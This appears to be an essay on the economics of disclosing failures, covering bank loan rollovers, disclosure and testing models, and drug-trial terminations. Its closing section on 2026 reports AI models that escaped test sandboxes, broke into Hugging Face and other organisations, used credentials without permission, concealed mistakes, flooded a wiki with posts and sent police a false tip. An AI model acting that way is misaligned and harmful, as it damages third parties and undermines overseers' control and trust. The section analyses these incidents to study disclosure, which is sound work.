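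Rajan's evidence came from the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s. Banks there had expanded their property lending at twice the national rate, and 46 insured banks failed in 1991. He found the evidence consistent with his theory, and Halac and Kremer cite it as showing that banks rolled over bad debt in good times. It is weaker evidence about why they did so, since a bank may also keep lending because it expects the borrower to recover, or because recording the loss would leave it with less capital than regulators require.

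Halac and Kremer also cite a 2013 Wall Street Journal report on Chinese banks. In 2012 these banks reported a low share of bad loans by international standards, which the newspaper attributed to their habit of extending, restructuring or selling loans instead of admitting that they had gone bad. Some banks used informal lenders to get around limits on rolling over loans. A borrower would take out a short-term, high-interest loan from one of these lenders, repay the bank, and receive a new bank loan two or three weeks later. The bank's records would then show a repaid loan and a new one, with no sign that the borrower had been in trouble.

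### Options that nobody puts on record

Managers can also avoid creating evidence. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, study people who expect others to judge their decisions with hindsight. Suppose A's engineers compare two monitors and choose the one that looks better. If it later lets through an attack the other would have stopped, the rejected design will embarrass them, even if their choice was sensible at the time. They could have avoided this by never considering the second design.

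Cheung and Wang assume that a manager pays a scrutiny cost of

K × (payoff of the best option on record − payoff of the option chosen)

once everyone knows how things turned out. K measures how harsh the scrutiny is. The manager otherwise wants exactly what the investor wants.

In their example, the market has two equally likely outcomes. A legacy project pays 4 in both, while a novel project pays 8 in one and nothing in the other. If the manager develops the novel project, he privately receives a signal about the market that is right three times in four. He chooses the novel project after a favourable signal and the legacy project after an unfavourable one.

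| Signal | Project chosen | Expected payoff | Average shortfall, all options on record | Average shortfall, novel project recorded only if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Novel | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Unfavourable | Legacy | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each row has a shortfall of 1 because the signal is wrong a quarter of the time, and the other project would then have paid 4 more. Developing both projects is therefore worth 5 − K to the manager if he must disclose every option, and 5 − K/2 if he doesn't have to disclose a novel project he rejects. Developing only the legacy project is worth 4, with no scrutiny cost.

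- If K is below 1, he develops the novel project under either rule.
- If K is between 1 and 2, he develops it only if he can keep a rejection confidential.
- If K is above 2, he never develops it.

When K is in the middle range, compulsory disclosure reveals nothing about rejected projects because the manager stops creating them. It also lowers the average payoff from 5 to 4. For lower values of K, the rule produces a fuller record without changing which projects he develops.

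The example leaves out the benefits of disclosure, such as helping colleagues learn. In the general model, the manager discloses a rejected option if that benefit outweighs the extra scrutiny. Disclosing an option that would never have been the best choice adds no scrutiny. In this model, requiring A to publish only designs that had clearly failed would therefore do less harm than requiring it to publish everything its engineers had considered. Confidentiality does not protect a manager who launches the novel project and sees it fail.

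K is an assumption about how people judge and isn't derived from what the decision reveals about ability. Cheung and Wang note that it could also reflect the manager's own regret, which no disclosure rule would remove. They connect the example to a 2014 finding by Tian and Wang that companies innovate more when their venture capital backers tolerate failure. That finding is consistent with scrutiny discouraging novel projects, but it isn't a test of disclosure rules.

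### Choosing whether to look

A firm may prefer not to find out whether its safeguard works. It can avoid finding out by not running new tests or by not searching the data it already has. In 2026, Anthropic chose to search its past evaluation runs.

The 100 firms in the running example show how disclosure duties affect this decision. Suppose outsiders cannot see whether a firm has tested its project. A test shows success 60% of the time, which raises reputation to 0.67. If the firm may hide a failure, it gains from testing only when the result is good:

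gain from testing = 0.6 × (0.67 − reputation after silence)

The table compares this with a rule that forces firms to disclose whatever they find. It shows the average gain in reputation before subtracting the cost of the test.

| | Outsiders expect no firm to test | Outsiders expect every firm to test |
|---|---|---|
| Firms may hide failures | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Firms must disclose every result | 0 | 0 |

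If outsiders expect every firm to test, a firm's silence lowers its reputation to 0.25, which makes testing more attractive. When a test costs between 0.10 and 0.25 in units of reputation, firms that may hide failures test if outsiders expect them to and otherwise do not.

A perfectly enforced disclosure duty removes this pressure. Outsiders then know that a silent firm has not tested, so its reputation stays at 0.50. Firms that test also average 0.50, so a firm will test only if it values the result for other reasons, such as being able to repair a fault before an accident.

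The duty to disclose is therefore most useful when firms would test anyway, and most harmful when they test mainly to impress outsiders. Those firms stop testing, so even they no longer learn of the failures they used to hide. A legal requirement to test would prevent this, though a firm that resented it could still choose an easy test.

If firms know something about their own ability, outsiders' expectations can lead them to test even under a disclosure duty. In the running example, an able firm that tests can expect an average reputation of 0.58, and a less able one 0.42. Outsiders who expect able firms to test can then hold the lack of a test against a firm, which gives less able firms a reason to test too.

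*Dynamic Information Acquisition and Optimal Disclosure Frequency* (Lee and Marinovic, 2023) follows this decision over time. A manager sometimes receives information about his firm's value by chance and can pay to receive it sooner. As in Dye's approach, he discloses good news and hides bad news, so the share price falls the longer he stays silent. At first he does not search, because investors know as much as he does. If he still has learned nothing, he eventually starts searching in the hope of finding good news that will correct the price.

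A silent firm's reputation falls faster if investors think it is searching. With the rates in one of Lee and Marinovic's illustrations, a reputation of 0.85 falls to about 0.50 after five periods of silence if investors think the firm is searching, compared with about 0.77 if they think it is not.

Lee and Marinovic then add a date on which the manager must reveal whatever he knows. He stops searching shortly before that date, because he would soon have to reveal any bad news he found. Frequent compulsory disclosure can therefore leave investors with less information. It can also weaken the manager's incentive to invest in the firm's quality, since he expects fewer chances to show good results. But searching is costly, and if managers do too much of it, frequent disclosure saves money by reducing it. Which effect matters more depends on how strongly investment responds to information.

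Blame for bad outcomes can lead to more testing, which is the opposite of the effect of a duty to publish test results. In Cheung and Wang's model, harsher scrutiny makes a more informative test more valuable to a physician, because better information reduces the chance of choosing a treatment that looks wrong afterwards. They use this to interpret Frakes and Gruber's 2019 study of the US Military Health System, where active-duty patients treated at military facilities cannot sue for negligence. This immunity reduced diagnostic testing by about 22%, with no measurable worsening in deaths, unplanned readmissions or patient safety. Much of the extra testing under liability therefore seems to have had little medical value. Cheung and Wang do not claim that hindsight scrutiny is the only explanation for it.

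They also warn about protecting physicians only when they follow a clinical guideline. Such protection could reduce unnecessary tests, but it would make physicians less willing to consider a treatment outside the guideline that might suit a patient better.

### Paying people to reveal what they find

The person who investigates a project may also hide the result from the employer. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, considers a firm that pays a scientist to work on a project of unknown quality. The firm sees whether the project succeeds, but not whether the scientist works or what he finds along the way. In the main model, a finding is good news because it can occur only if the project's quality is high. The contract has to deter the scientist from both shirking and hiding a finding.

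In Li's example, effort costs the scientist 1 per period. His effort succeeds half the time if the project's quality is high and a tenth of the time if it is low. A scientist with a finding knows that quality is high, so a success bonus of 2 is enough to cover the cost of his effort. Without a finding, he is less confident and needs a larger bonus. If the firm could observe findings, it would offer a bonus of 3.68 for up to three periods and cut it to 2 as soon as a finding arrived.

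When only the scientist can see the finding, this contract gives him a reason to hide it. If he makes a finding in the first period but has not yet succeeded, he can say nothing and work for the higher bonus in the next two periods. Staying silent is worth 1.26 to him after the cost of effort, while reporting the finding is worth nothing.

The firm's best response is to set the bonuses in advance at 3.57, 3.61 and 3.68 for the first three periods and 2 after that, whatever the scientist reports. A scientist with no finding stops after the third period, and one with a finding continues until he succeeds, so the firm can infer the finding from his decision to continue. Hard evidence does not help the firm do better, because a scientist who cannot fake a finding can still conceal one.

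Bad news can be easier to obtain. Li identifies conditions under which the firm stops the project after bad news and the scientist has no reason to misreport. However, Li's scientist loses no reputation when a project ends, whereas Halac and Kremer's manager does. To persuade the manager to admit failure, a contract would also have to make up for the damage to his reputation, for example by guaranteeing him another project.

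## What is lost, and sometimes gained, when failures stay private

Paying a manager to admit a failure makes sense only if the admission is worth more to others than he loses by making it. In the running example, when half of all firms hold evidence about their projects, admitting a failure lowers a firm's reputation from 0.43 to 0.25. If a full reputation is worth 100, the firm loses about 18.

Now call the firm A, and suppose another firm, B, is about to adopt the same method. A warning would spare B a 30% chance of losing 200, so it is worth 60 to B, but giving it would cost A 18. A would speak up only if it bore about 30% of B's loss or if B could pay for the warning. With five firms in B's position, A's silence would cost them 300 on average, while warning them would still cost A 18.

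### Why lost reputation is mostly a transfer

The 60 is a loss to society, but the 18 mostly isn't, because other firms gain what A loses. Of 100 firms in the example, 30 can prove a success, 20 know that they failed and 50 have no evidence. Their reputations depend on what firms disclose:

| | Success (30 firms) | Failure (20 firms) | No evidence (50 firms) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms disclose nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
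| Firms disclose only successes | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Firms disclose everything | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average never changes, because a disclosure rule can change how outsiders group the firms but not how many of them are able.

If one of the 20 firms hiding a failure disclosed it, and outsiders adjusted their view of the 69 firms that stayed silent, each of those firms would gain about 0.26 on the scale where a full reputation is worth 100. Their combined gain would equal the 18 that the disclosing firm lost.

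This result holds only if outsiders are right on average. If they overestimate silent firms, as the receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment did, disclosure lowers average reputation by correcting their mistake. The value of a reputation must also rise in proportion to the reputation. If one admission bankrupts a sound firm, small gains for 69 others may not make up for it.

### When reputation matters to welfare

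Reputation also affects welfare when it changes what people do, for example by directing customers to safer firms. Suppose firms' next projects fail at the same rates as their last ones, and each failure costs a customer 200. A firm with a known failure has a 50% chance of failing again, compared with 40% for a firm with no evidence. A customer who learns of the failure and switches to a firm with no evidence saves 20 on average. But firms with a proven success fail only 33% of the time. If they can serve every customer, nobody needs to choose among the firms that stay silent, so disclosing failures has no added benefit.

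Concern for reputation can also give a firm a reason to take care. Suppose a firm can take unseen precautions that lower its chance of failure by 10 percentage points. If it may hide failures, a success raises its reputation from 0.43 to 0.67, but only in the half of cases where it obtains evidence. The precautions are then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 24 = 1.2 to its reputation. If it must disclose failures, the gap in reputation between success and failure is 42, so the precautions are worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 42 = 2.1. Both rewards are far too small if a failure does 200 of harm to outsiders, because the precautions would prevent 20 of harm on average.

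When disclosure is voluntary, the threat of losing reputation encourages firms to take care, but it can also deter them from reporting failures that others could learn from. Suppose a warning from A is worth 60 to B, and A bears half of B's loss, or 30, if it stays silent. If a full reputation is worth 100, A gains between 18 and 25 by hiding its failure, depending on how many other firms hide theirs. This is less than 30, so A warns B. If a full reputation is worth 200, A gains at least 36 by hiding, so it stays silent and B loses the warning. Doubling the value of a full reputation also raises the reputational reward for care only from 2.1 to 2.4, because firms now hide their failures.

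If A could warn B without the market finding out, B would still learn of the failure, but A's reward for care would stay at 1.2. That matters less if A has other reasons to be careful, such as the damage an accident would do to A itself. Weaker discipline did no measurable harm to the patients of US military doctors. Harsh scrutiny can also discourage experiments. In Swank and Visser's model, a market that compares firms can raise welfare even though it ends useful communication between them.

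### What drug developers learn from failed rivals

The value of 60 for a warning is an assumption. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, measured how drug developers respond when a competitor's project fails. He followed about 10,600 projects, each testing one drug for one disease, in phase II clinical trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works.

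A rival's failure gives a developer a reason to continue, because it leaves more of the market to the remaining firms, but it may also reveal a problem that the developer's own drug shares and so give it a reason to stop. To separate these effects, Krieger classified rivals by the disease they were treating and by their technology (the biological target a drug acts on and its effect on that target). He then compared how often developers ended projects in the two quarters after a rival's failure with how often they ended projects of the same age, for the same disease, without a recent rival failure.

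| Project that failed | Change in the rate at which developers ended their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | 109% higher |
| Different disease, same technology | 17% higher |
| Same disease, different technology | No significant change |

Developers ended about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so a 109% increase raises that rate to roughly 2.5%. When a drug that used a different technology failed, developers facing little competition became more likely to continue, which is consistent with their hoping for a larger share of the market.

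Krieger also describes a 2018 case in which Incyte announced the failure of a cancer drug that blocked an enzyme called IDO. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited the failure of Incyte's drug. Bristol-Myers also ended three trials of a drug with the same target.

Two similar drugs might fail at about the same time because they share a flaw, even if neither developer learns from the other. To test for this, Krieger looked separately at projects that were probably too young to have produced their own results, and found effects of similar size. Terminations also did not rise before the rival's announcement. Projects in phase III, the final stage of trials, did not respond to failures in phase II, presumably because their developers already had better evidence.

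Krieger estimates that without this learning, developers would have ended 129 fewer projects, about 5% of the total, and kept trials going for 1,683 more project-quarters. He estimates that the learning redirected more than US$2 billion. The calculation is rough because it assumes that developers would have started the same projects either way. It also does not establish whether they were right to stop, since some of the abandoned drugs might have worked.

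Public failures may also influence which projects firms start. Developers with many rivals using the same technology ended their projects about 24% more often. Krieger takes this as a sign that firms start riskier projects when they expect to learn from other firms' results. He warns that this could draw too many firms into the same technologies and leave others unexplored.

The results suggest that a warning is most useful when both the method and its use match those of the firm being warned. If B planned to use A's kind of monitor on very different agents, it might reasonably give A's failure less weight. The study cannot show how willing firms are to disclose failures voluntarily, because drug developers must register their trials, and investors and competitors follow those trials closely.

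### Dead ends that rivals repeat

Firms may hide failures even when they have no reputation to protect. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that start on a risky line of research, which may lead to a valuable discovery or a dead end. A safe line offers a smaller but certain prize to whichever firm completes it first. Successes are public, but a firm that reaches a dead end can quietly switch to the safe line while its rival keeps working on the risky one.

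Suppose the safe prize is worth 200. Each firm spends 100 a year on research, makes one discovery a year on average and discounts the future at 10% a year. Under Akcigit and Liu's assumptions, the values below apply once one firm has found that the risky line is a dead end. The calculation assumes that an uninformed rival continues until it reaches the dead end itself or sees the other firm win the safe prize.

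| | Firm that found the dead end | Rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the rival | 48 | 48 | 95 |
| Says nothing | 70 | −25 | 45 |

The firm gains about 23 by staying silent, and its rival loses about 73. Both would be better off if the rival paid the firm an amount between these to disclose the failure. But the rival cannot judge what the information is worth before hearing it, and has no need to pay afterwards. Akcigit and Liu therefore propose a third party that collects money from both firms in advance and pays them for revealing dead ends promptly.

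Hidden failures can also lead firms to abandon good research. A firm that sees no success from its rival begins to suspect that the rival has found a dead end and moved on. Let g be the initial chance that the risky line is good, and h the rate at which the rival makes discoveries. If the firm has found nothing and seen nothing by time t, then

P(good | no news) = g / [1 + (1 − g)ht]

If the line is good, the firm sees no news only if its rival has discovered nothing, which has probability e^(−ht). If the line is a dead end, the firm also sees no news when the rival has discovered this but not yet completed the safe line, which adds a probability of hte^(−ht). With g = 0.5 and one discovery a year, the firm's confidence that the line is good falls to 0.33 after one year without news and 0.25 after two, whereas it would stay at 0.5 if firms announced dead ends.

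The less productive firm gives up first, because it expects its faster rival to have found an answer by now. In this model, secrecy therefore leads firms to stay on bad lines of research too long and abandon good ones too soon.

Akcigit and Liu rely on industry reports rather than their own data for the scale of repeated dead ends in drug development. Krieger's study suggests that drug firms do learn of many late failures. Repeated dead ends are probably more common in early laboratory work, which is easier to keep secret than a clinical trial.

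### Why disclosure may not help in a race

In *Information disclosure in preemption races*, Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025) reach a less favourable conclusion about disclosure. In their model, firms consider investing in the same project, and only the first to invest can earn anything from it. Each firm can watch its own tests for free before deciding. A bad project eventually fails these tests and a good one never does, so firms become more confident the longer they go without a failure.

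Suppose two firms are racing to invest in a project. A good project is worth 100 to the first investor, investing costs 60, and half of projects are good. Investing immediately would lose 10 on average. A firm breaks even on average once it believes the project has a 60% chance of being good.

If failures are public, each firm learns from both firms' tests. If a bad project fails each firm's tests at a rate of 0.4 a year, the firms become 60% confident that the project is good after about six months without a failure, and they invest. If failures are private, a firm cannot tell whether its rival is still waiting or has found a failure and given up. A firm that wins the race may have won because its rival had found a failure, a problem called the winner's curse. When failures are private, no firm invests in the first year, and some wait much longer.

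Firms expect to make no profit on the project whether or not they disclose failures. If investing at some date were profitable, a rival would invest slightly earlier, so firms invest as soon as they expect to break even. Out of 100 projects, they invest in all 50 good ones and about 33 of the 50 bad ones. They spend 83.3 × 60 = 5,000 and earn 50 × 100 = 5,000. Disclosing failures leads firms to invest earlier but changes none of these numbers.

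Disclosure would raise welfare if a planner could choose the date of investment, because the extra information would help firms avoid bad projects instead of letting them invest sooner. The result also depends on measuring welfare by the firms' own gains. If each bad investment cost outsiders another 30, the average investment would lose society 12. A planner who could not stop the race would then prefer failures to stay private, because firms would invest later. But secrecy would only delay the harm, since firms would still invest in 33 bad projects. If good projects brought customers large benefits, the planner would prefer failures to be public.

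Bobtcheff and colleagues have changed how they present this argument. In the abstract of their 2021 draft, *Negative results in science*, they described a cautious planner's preference for secrecy as a rationale against requiring scientists to publish negative results. In the 2025 revision, they present it as a possible rationale under particular preferences. Their main conclusions are now that disclosure doesn't affect welfare when firms are alike and can raise or lower it when firms differ.

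A firm that hides more of its failures than its rival has an advantage, because it learns more from the rival's tests than the rival learns from its tests. The rival therefore takes longer to become confident enough to invest, which gives the more secretive firm time to continue testing and avoid some bad projects. The table applies the formula to the example. The last column covers a less severe race, in which a firm that comes second still earns 20 from a good project. That column leaves out the 20 in combined earnings that the two firms are sure to receive however much they disclose.

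| Chance that each firm discloses a failure | Value when the winner takes all | Value when second place pays 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% and 50% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% and 100% | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 100% and 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% and 100% | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Suppose a regulator raises both firms' disclosure by 50 percentage points, from 0% and 50% to 50% and 100%. Value falls from 3.3 to 2.7 if the winner takes all, but rises from 3.3 to 3.7 if second place pays. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that governments should make such races less severe before they promote transparency.

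If firms can choose how much to disclose in return for a subsidy, neither discloses without one and both disclose when it is large. In either case, the firms behave alike and gain nothing. In the winner-takes-all example, the best subsidy is about 6.7 for each disclosed failure. Each firm then discloses with a probability of one half, so only one of them discloses half the time, and the average value is 3.3.

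These gains are small compared with a prize of 100, and they depend on one firm concealing what it knows. A regulator would struggle to defend such an arrangement if the concealed failures could injure people. The finding that disclosure can speed up a race has wider relevance, because firms that know others would have reported a failure may treat the absence of reports as permission to go ahead.

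### Releasing bad news at once and good news later

When a new medical treatment appears, many people would rather wait and see how it works for others. Knoepfle and Salmi (2024), in *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, study a setting like this, where each person decides when to adopt a new technology and every adoption may produce evidence about whether it works. If everyone waits for others to go first, evidence accumulates slowly. A central body receives the evidence and decides when to release it, but cannot invent any.

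The best policy for the adopters as a whole is to release bad news immediately and hold back good news until a fixed date. Suppose a person who adopts the technology gains 100 if it works and loses 100 if it does not, and it has a 70% chance of working. Someone who plans to adopt in six months saves 30 on average if any evidence of failure is certain to arrive before then. Whether the evidence arrives in the first month or the fifth makes no difference to this person.

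Good news has a different effect, because this person intends to adopt anyway. Hearing it today instead of in six months only lets them adopt earlier, which is worth about 3.4 on average if people discount the future at 10% a year. But the prospect of early good news gives people more reason to wait. Delaying the news encourages them to adopt sooner, so evidence of any problem also appears sooner.

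Hiding bad news would also speed up adoption, but it would deprive later adopters of information that protects them. Knoepfle and Salmi find that their policy makes everyone better off than releasing all evidence immediately would. They compare it to clinical trials in which researchers must report serious side effects promptly but publish the benefits only at the end.

### Which assumptions separate the results

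The models reach different conclusions about disclosure partly because they differ in what firms spend while unaware of a rival's failure. In Akcigit and Liu's model, firms pay for research every day, so a hidden dead end wastes a rival's money until the rival finds it too. Drug trials also cost money as they run, which is why the terminations Krieger studied could save so much. In the race modeled by Bobtcheff and colleagues, firms learn for free and pay only when they invest. Disclosure therefore saves them nothing while they wait, and competition cancels out the benefit of learning faster.

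Adopters in Knoepfle and Salmi's model also face no penalty for waiting, but they do not compete, so one person's adoption does not reduce what the technology is worth to another. The danger is therefore that people act too late rather than too early. The central body in the model also has no reputation or market share to protect. A developer with the same evidence would have the opposite incentive, to announce good news at once and delay bad news.

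A's monitor does not fit any of these models exactly. B can respond to a warning without abandoning its product, so the warning is worth close to the full 60, even if the two firms are competing. It is worth less if B responds by cutting its own tests and launching sooner. Competition can eliminate the developers' profits without eliminating the gains to outsiders.

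## What AI developers disclosed in 2026, and when

In 2026, several AI developers faced a choice like that of the hypothetical Firm A. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google each said that one of their models had entered another organisation's systems during a test. The law gave developers much discretion over disclosure. For example, a California official said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

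The Hugging Face dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, and those for Anthropic's July disclosure come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) lists the admissions by Meta and Google. Hoefer (2026) describes Anthropic's October disclosure in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. In *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) call the Australian case a breach of the country's health-system database.

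| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders were told | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after earlier warning signs | 21 July | Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | Victims from 27 July, public 30 July | A review that Anthropic began after OpenAI's disclosure |
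| Meta model enters another company's systems | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki with posts | May | Unclear | 4 September | Outside researchers published it |
| OpenAI model enters the Australian Medicare portal | June | August | Australian government, 10 September | Unclear |
| Six incidents at OpenAI | From October 2025 | Unclear | 16 September | OpenAI's new disclosure policy |
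| Google model enters three companies' systems | May | Unclear | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal asked Google |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July | Late September | Police, early October | Anthropic detected it |
| Anthropic model files US visa applications | May and August | Unclear | October | Anthropic reported it to the government |

### What the record leaves out

The table contains only incidents that were both noticed and made public. Two developers could each have 20 incidents in a year, but one might find 16 and report them all while the other finds eight and reports four. Counting reports would make the first developer look four times as dangerous, even though it was more careful and more candid.

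By late July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed cases of models getting out of test environments. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) cautioned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had no such cases. At about the same time, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler noted that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Meta and Google later reported their own incidents. Disclosures from four developers make isolated bad luck a less likely explanation, but they do not show how often such incidents happen across the industry.

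The delays in the table are also a biased sample. An incident from May that becomes public in September is recorded as a four-month delay, but one that is still hidden is not recorded at all. The true average delay is therefore longer than the one outsiders can calculate.

Anthropic's large review of evaluation runs in July missed some incidents. The company checked 141,006 runs for models that had reached the internet from test environments meant to be sealed. It found six runs, belonging to three incidents, in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. In September it disclosed a fourth hacking incident, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. In October it disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when a practice form failed to load. Some were submitted in May, before the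 July review, and others in August, after Anthropic had published its first findings.

### Who spoke first

Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had collected and called Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

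OpenAI told the public only a day later. But by then the victim held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so silence would not have kept the incident secret for long. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI would disclose a failure that nobody else could trace.

Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A day after they published their findings, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Google confirmed its own May incident only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Neither case proves concealment, because it is unclear when the two companies learned of the incidents.

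OpenAI said in explanation that developers had no standard for reporting such events. Gizmodo reported that the company wrote it was "past time" to define when it shares them. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) noted that OpenAI had signed a European code of practice with reporting deadlines, but conceded that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the code's categories cleanly. OpenAI's explanation is at least plausible. As in Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach's experiments, people may not share a failure because they do not see that it would be useful to anyone.

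Anthropic's July disclosure is the best evidence of willingness to report. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third when it published. In the worst case, a model had extracted credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. Disclosing a failure this serious does not fit Dye's approach, which predicts that firms will publish mild failures and withhold severe ones. The six incidents OpenAI disclosed on 16 September fit that prediction better. They included models that concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, or uploaded files to public websites. OpenAI has described the Hugging Face break-in as more severe than anything else of its kind.

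Still, Anthropic could not have guaranteed secrecy by choosing not to publish. It had to tell the victims so that they could repair the damage, and any of them could then have spoken publicly. It published three days after it began to notify them.

Outsiders therefore raised the issue first in three of the nine entries, including the most damaging one. Four disclosures came from the developer's own review or policy, and it is unclear what prompted the other two.

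### Late detection and other reasons for delay

Where the dates are known, most of the delay in disclosure came before the developer knew what had happened. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents a week after the intrusion ended, and told the public the next day. Anthropic took at least twelve weeks to find its earliest incidents and another six days to publish them. It did not notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police for about two months, and told the police soon after it did. The police complained about the whole delay, including the time before Anthropic noticed the tip.

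In the Australian case, by contrast, OpenAI knew in August and told the government on 10 September, ten to forty days later. Late detection cannot explain that part of the delay.

It is also hard to say when a company "knows" something. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. Staff investigated alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. It accepted in the technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In the disclosure models, a firm either has the evidence or lacks it, but at OpenAI one team had evidence that another lacked.

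A firm can hide a failure by not looking for it, so late detection isn't always innocent. Anthropic had the records of its April tests all along but began searching them for break-ins only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It wrote that real-time monitoring or a more thorough review of the records could have revealed the problem sooner. This resembles the testing example, in which firms that may hide failures look for them only when outsiders expect them to. Before July, hardly anyone outside would have expected a developer to search old test records for break-ins. Deadlines that start when a developer becomes aware of a failure, like those in the European code, give it no reason to look for one sooner.

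Developers had reasons for delay that had nothing to do with reputation:

- **Security.** OpenAI's agents had used a flaw in another company's software that nobody else knew about. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) left the software unnamed, and it identified the product a week later. Anthropic held back most of its records to protect the victims.
- **Legal advice.** OpenAI hired outside lawyers, and technical experts to assist them. Hoefer notes that a candid report shows what a company knew and when, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer.
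- **Unfinished investigation.** On 21 July OpenAI called its findings preliminary. A week later it added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. It published the full technical report on 26 August.

Outsiders cannot easily tell these motives from a wish to protect reputation, since a lawyer who advises silence and an executive who fears embarrassment produce the same delay. These reasons can each justify holding back details, but they don't easily justify withholding a short notice that something has happened. OpenAI gave such a notice one day after it made the connection to Hugging Face, and its investigation continued for another five weeks. This example makes an unfinished investigation a weaker excuse for giving no early notice.

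### Whether one admission made the next cheaper

OpenAI's admission may have made the next one easier by making silence look worse. Once outsiders knew that one developer had found a break-in by its own models, they could suspect that others had checked their records too. Citibank's announcement about its bad loans may have pressured other banks in the same way.

It may also have made a failure look less damning, because a fault that several leading developers share reveals less about the ability of any one of them. A variant of the running example shows the size of this effect. Outsiders think it equally likely that failures depend on ability, at the usual rates of 20% and 60%, or that the whole industry has a problem and every firm fails 80% of the time. The cost of admitting a failure then depends on how many firms have already done so:

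| Firms that have admitted a failure | Chance of an industry-wide problem | Reputation of each firm that has admitted one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.47 |

All of them started at 0.50. The first firm to disclose a failure takes the largest loss, which gives firms a reason to let another go first. The first firm recovers part of its loss when others follow, so it has a reason to encourage them.

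Reputation may explain why OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July was followed by Anthropic's on 30 July and Meta's on 5 August, but other explanations are possible. Anthropic learned from OpenAI's statement what to search for, much as a drug developer can learn from another developer's failed trial where to look for problems. Meta's incident happened during testing by Irregular, an outside company that had also supplied the test environments in Anthropic's three cases. Anthropic had named Irregular about a week before Meta's disclosure, which gave anyone a reason to ask Irregular's other clients whether they had been affected. If Google already knew about its own incident, disclosures by three competitors were not enough to make it disclose that incident.

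Anthropic also distinguished its failure from OpenAI's. It praised OpenAI for publishing, but said that it had found its own incidents through an internal review, that they were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and that its most recent model had stopped once it identified the target as real. Outsiders who accept this comparison will think better of Anthropic, but they will not see OpenAI's failure as more ordinary. The industry-wide explanation protects firms that disclose early only if firms that disclose later do not distance themselves from the earlier ones.

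### Whether developers face a global market

Officials compare developers. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that OpenAI had quarantined the model at the centre of its incident, paused its largest planned training run and published a full technical report. It asked whether Anthropic would pause comparable training runs or deployments until METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had completed an independent review. It also asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, a question it said Anthropic had not answered.

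This is a global market in the sense that outsiders judge one developer by what another does, but they mostly compare responses to incidents because they see little of the safeguards used beforehand. Prat's analysis of visible decisions suggests that if outsiders expect an able developer to pause and publish, other developers will do the same, whether or not pausing suits their case. Here the pressure to conform favours disclosure, whereas in Prat's example it led managers to approve faulty monitors.

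Swank and Visser predict that firms under a global market will hide their methods' failures from each other. A developer that promotes its own practices as an industry standard has some of the same incentive. OpenAI hopes that its disclosure policy will inform shared standards, and Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to carry out reviews like its own. Each would look better if others followed. The public record cannot show whether either has warned competitors about weaknesses in a method it recommends.

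Swank and Visser's model fits badly in other respects. In the model, the market never learns how well a method works, but real incidents leave evidence that other people hold. The researchers who investigated the German wiki rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. The State Department had the visa applications, and the Philadelphia police had the tip. Developers can therefore exchange evidence, while the firms in the model have only cheap talk. Developers also risk exposure if they keep quiet.

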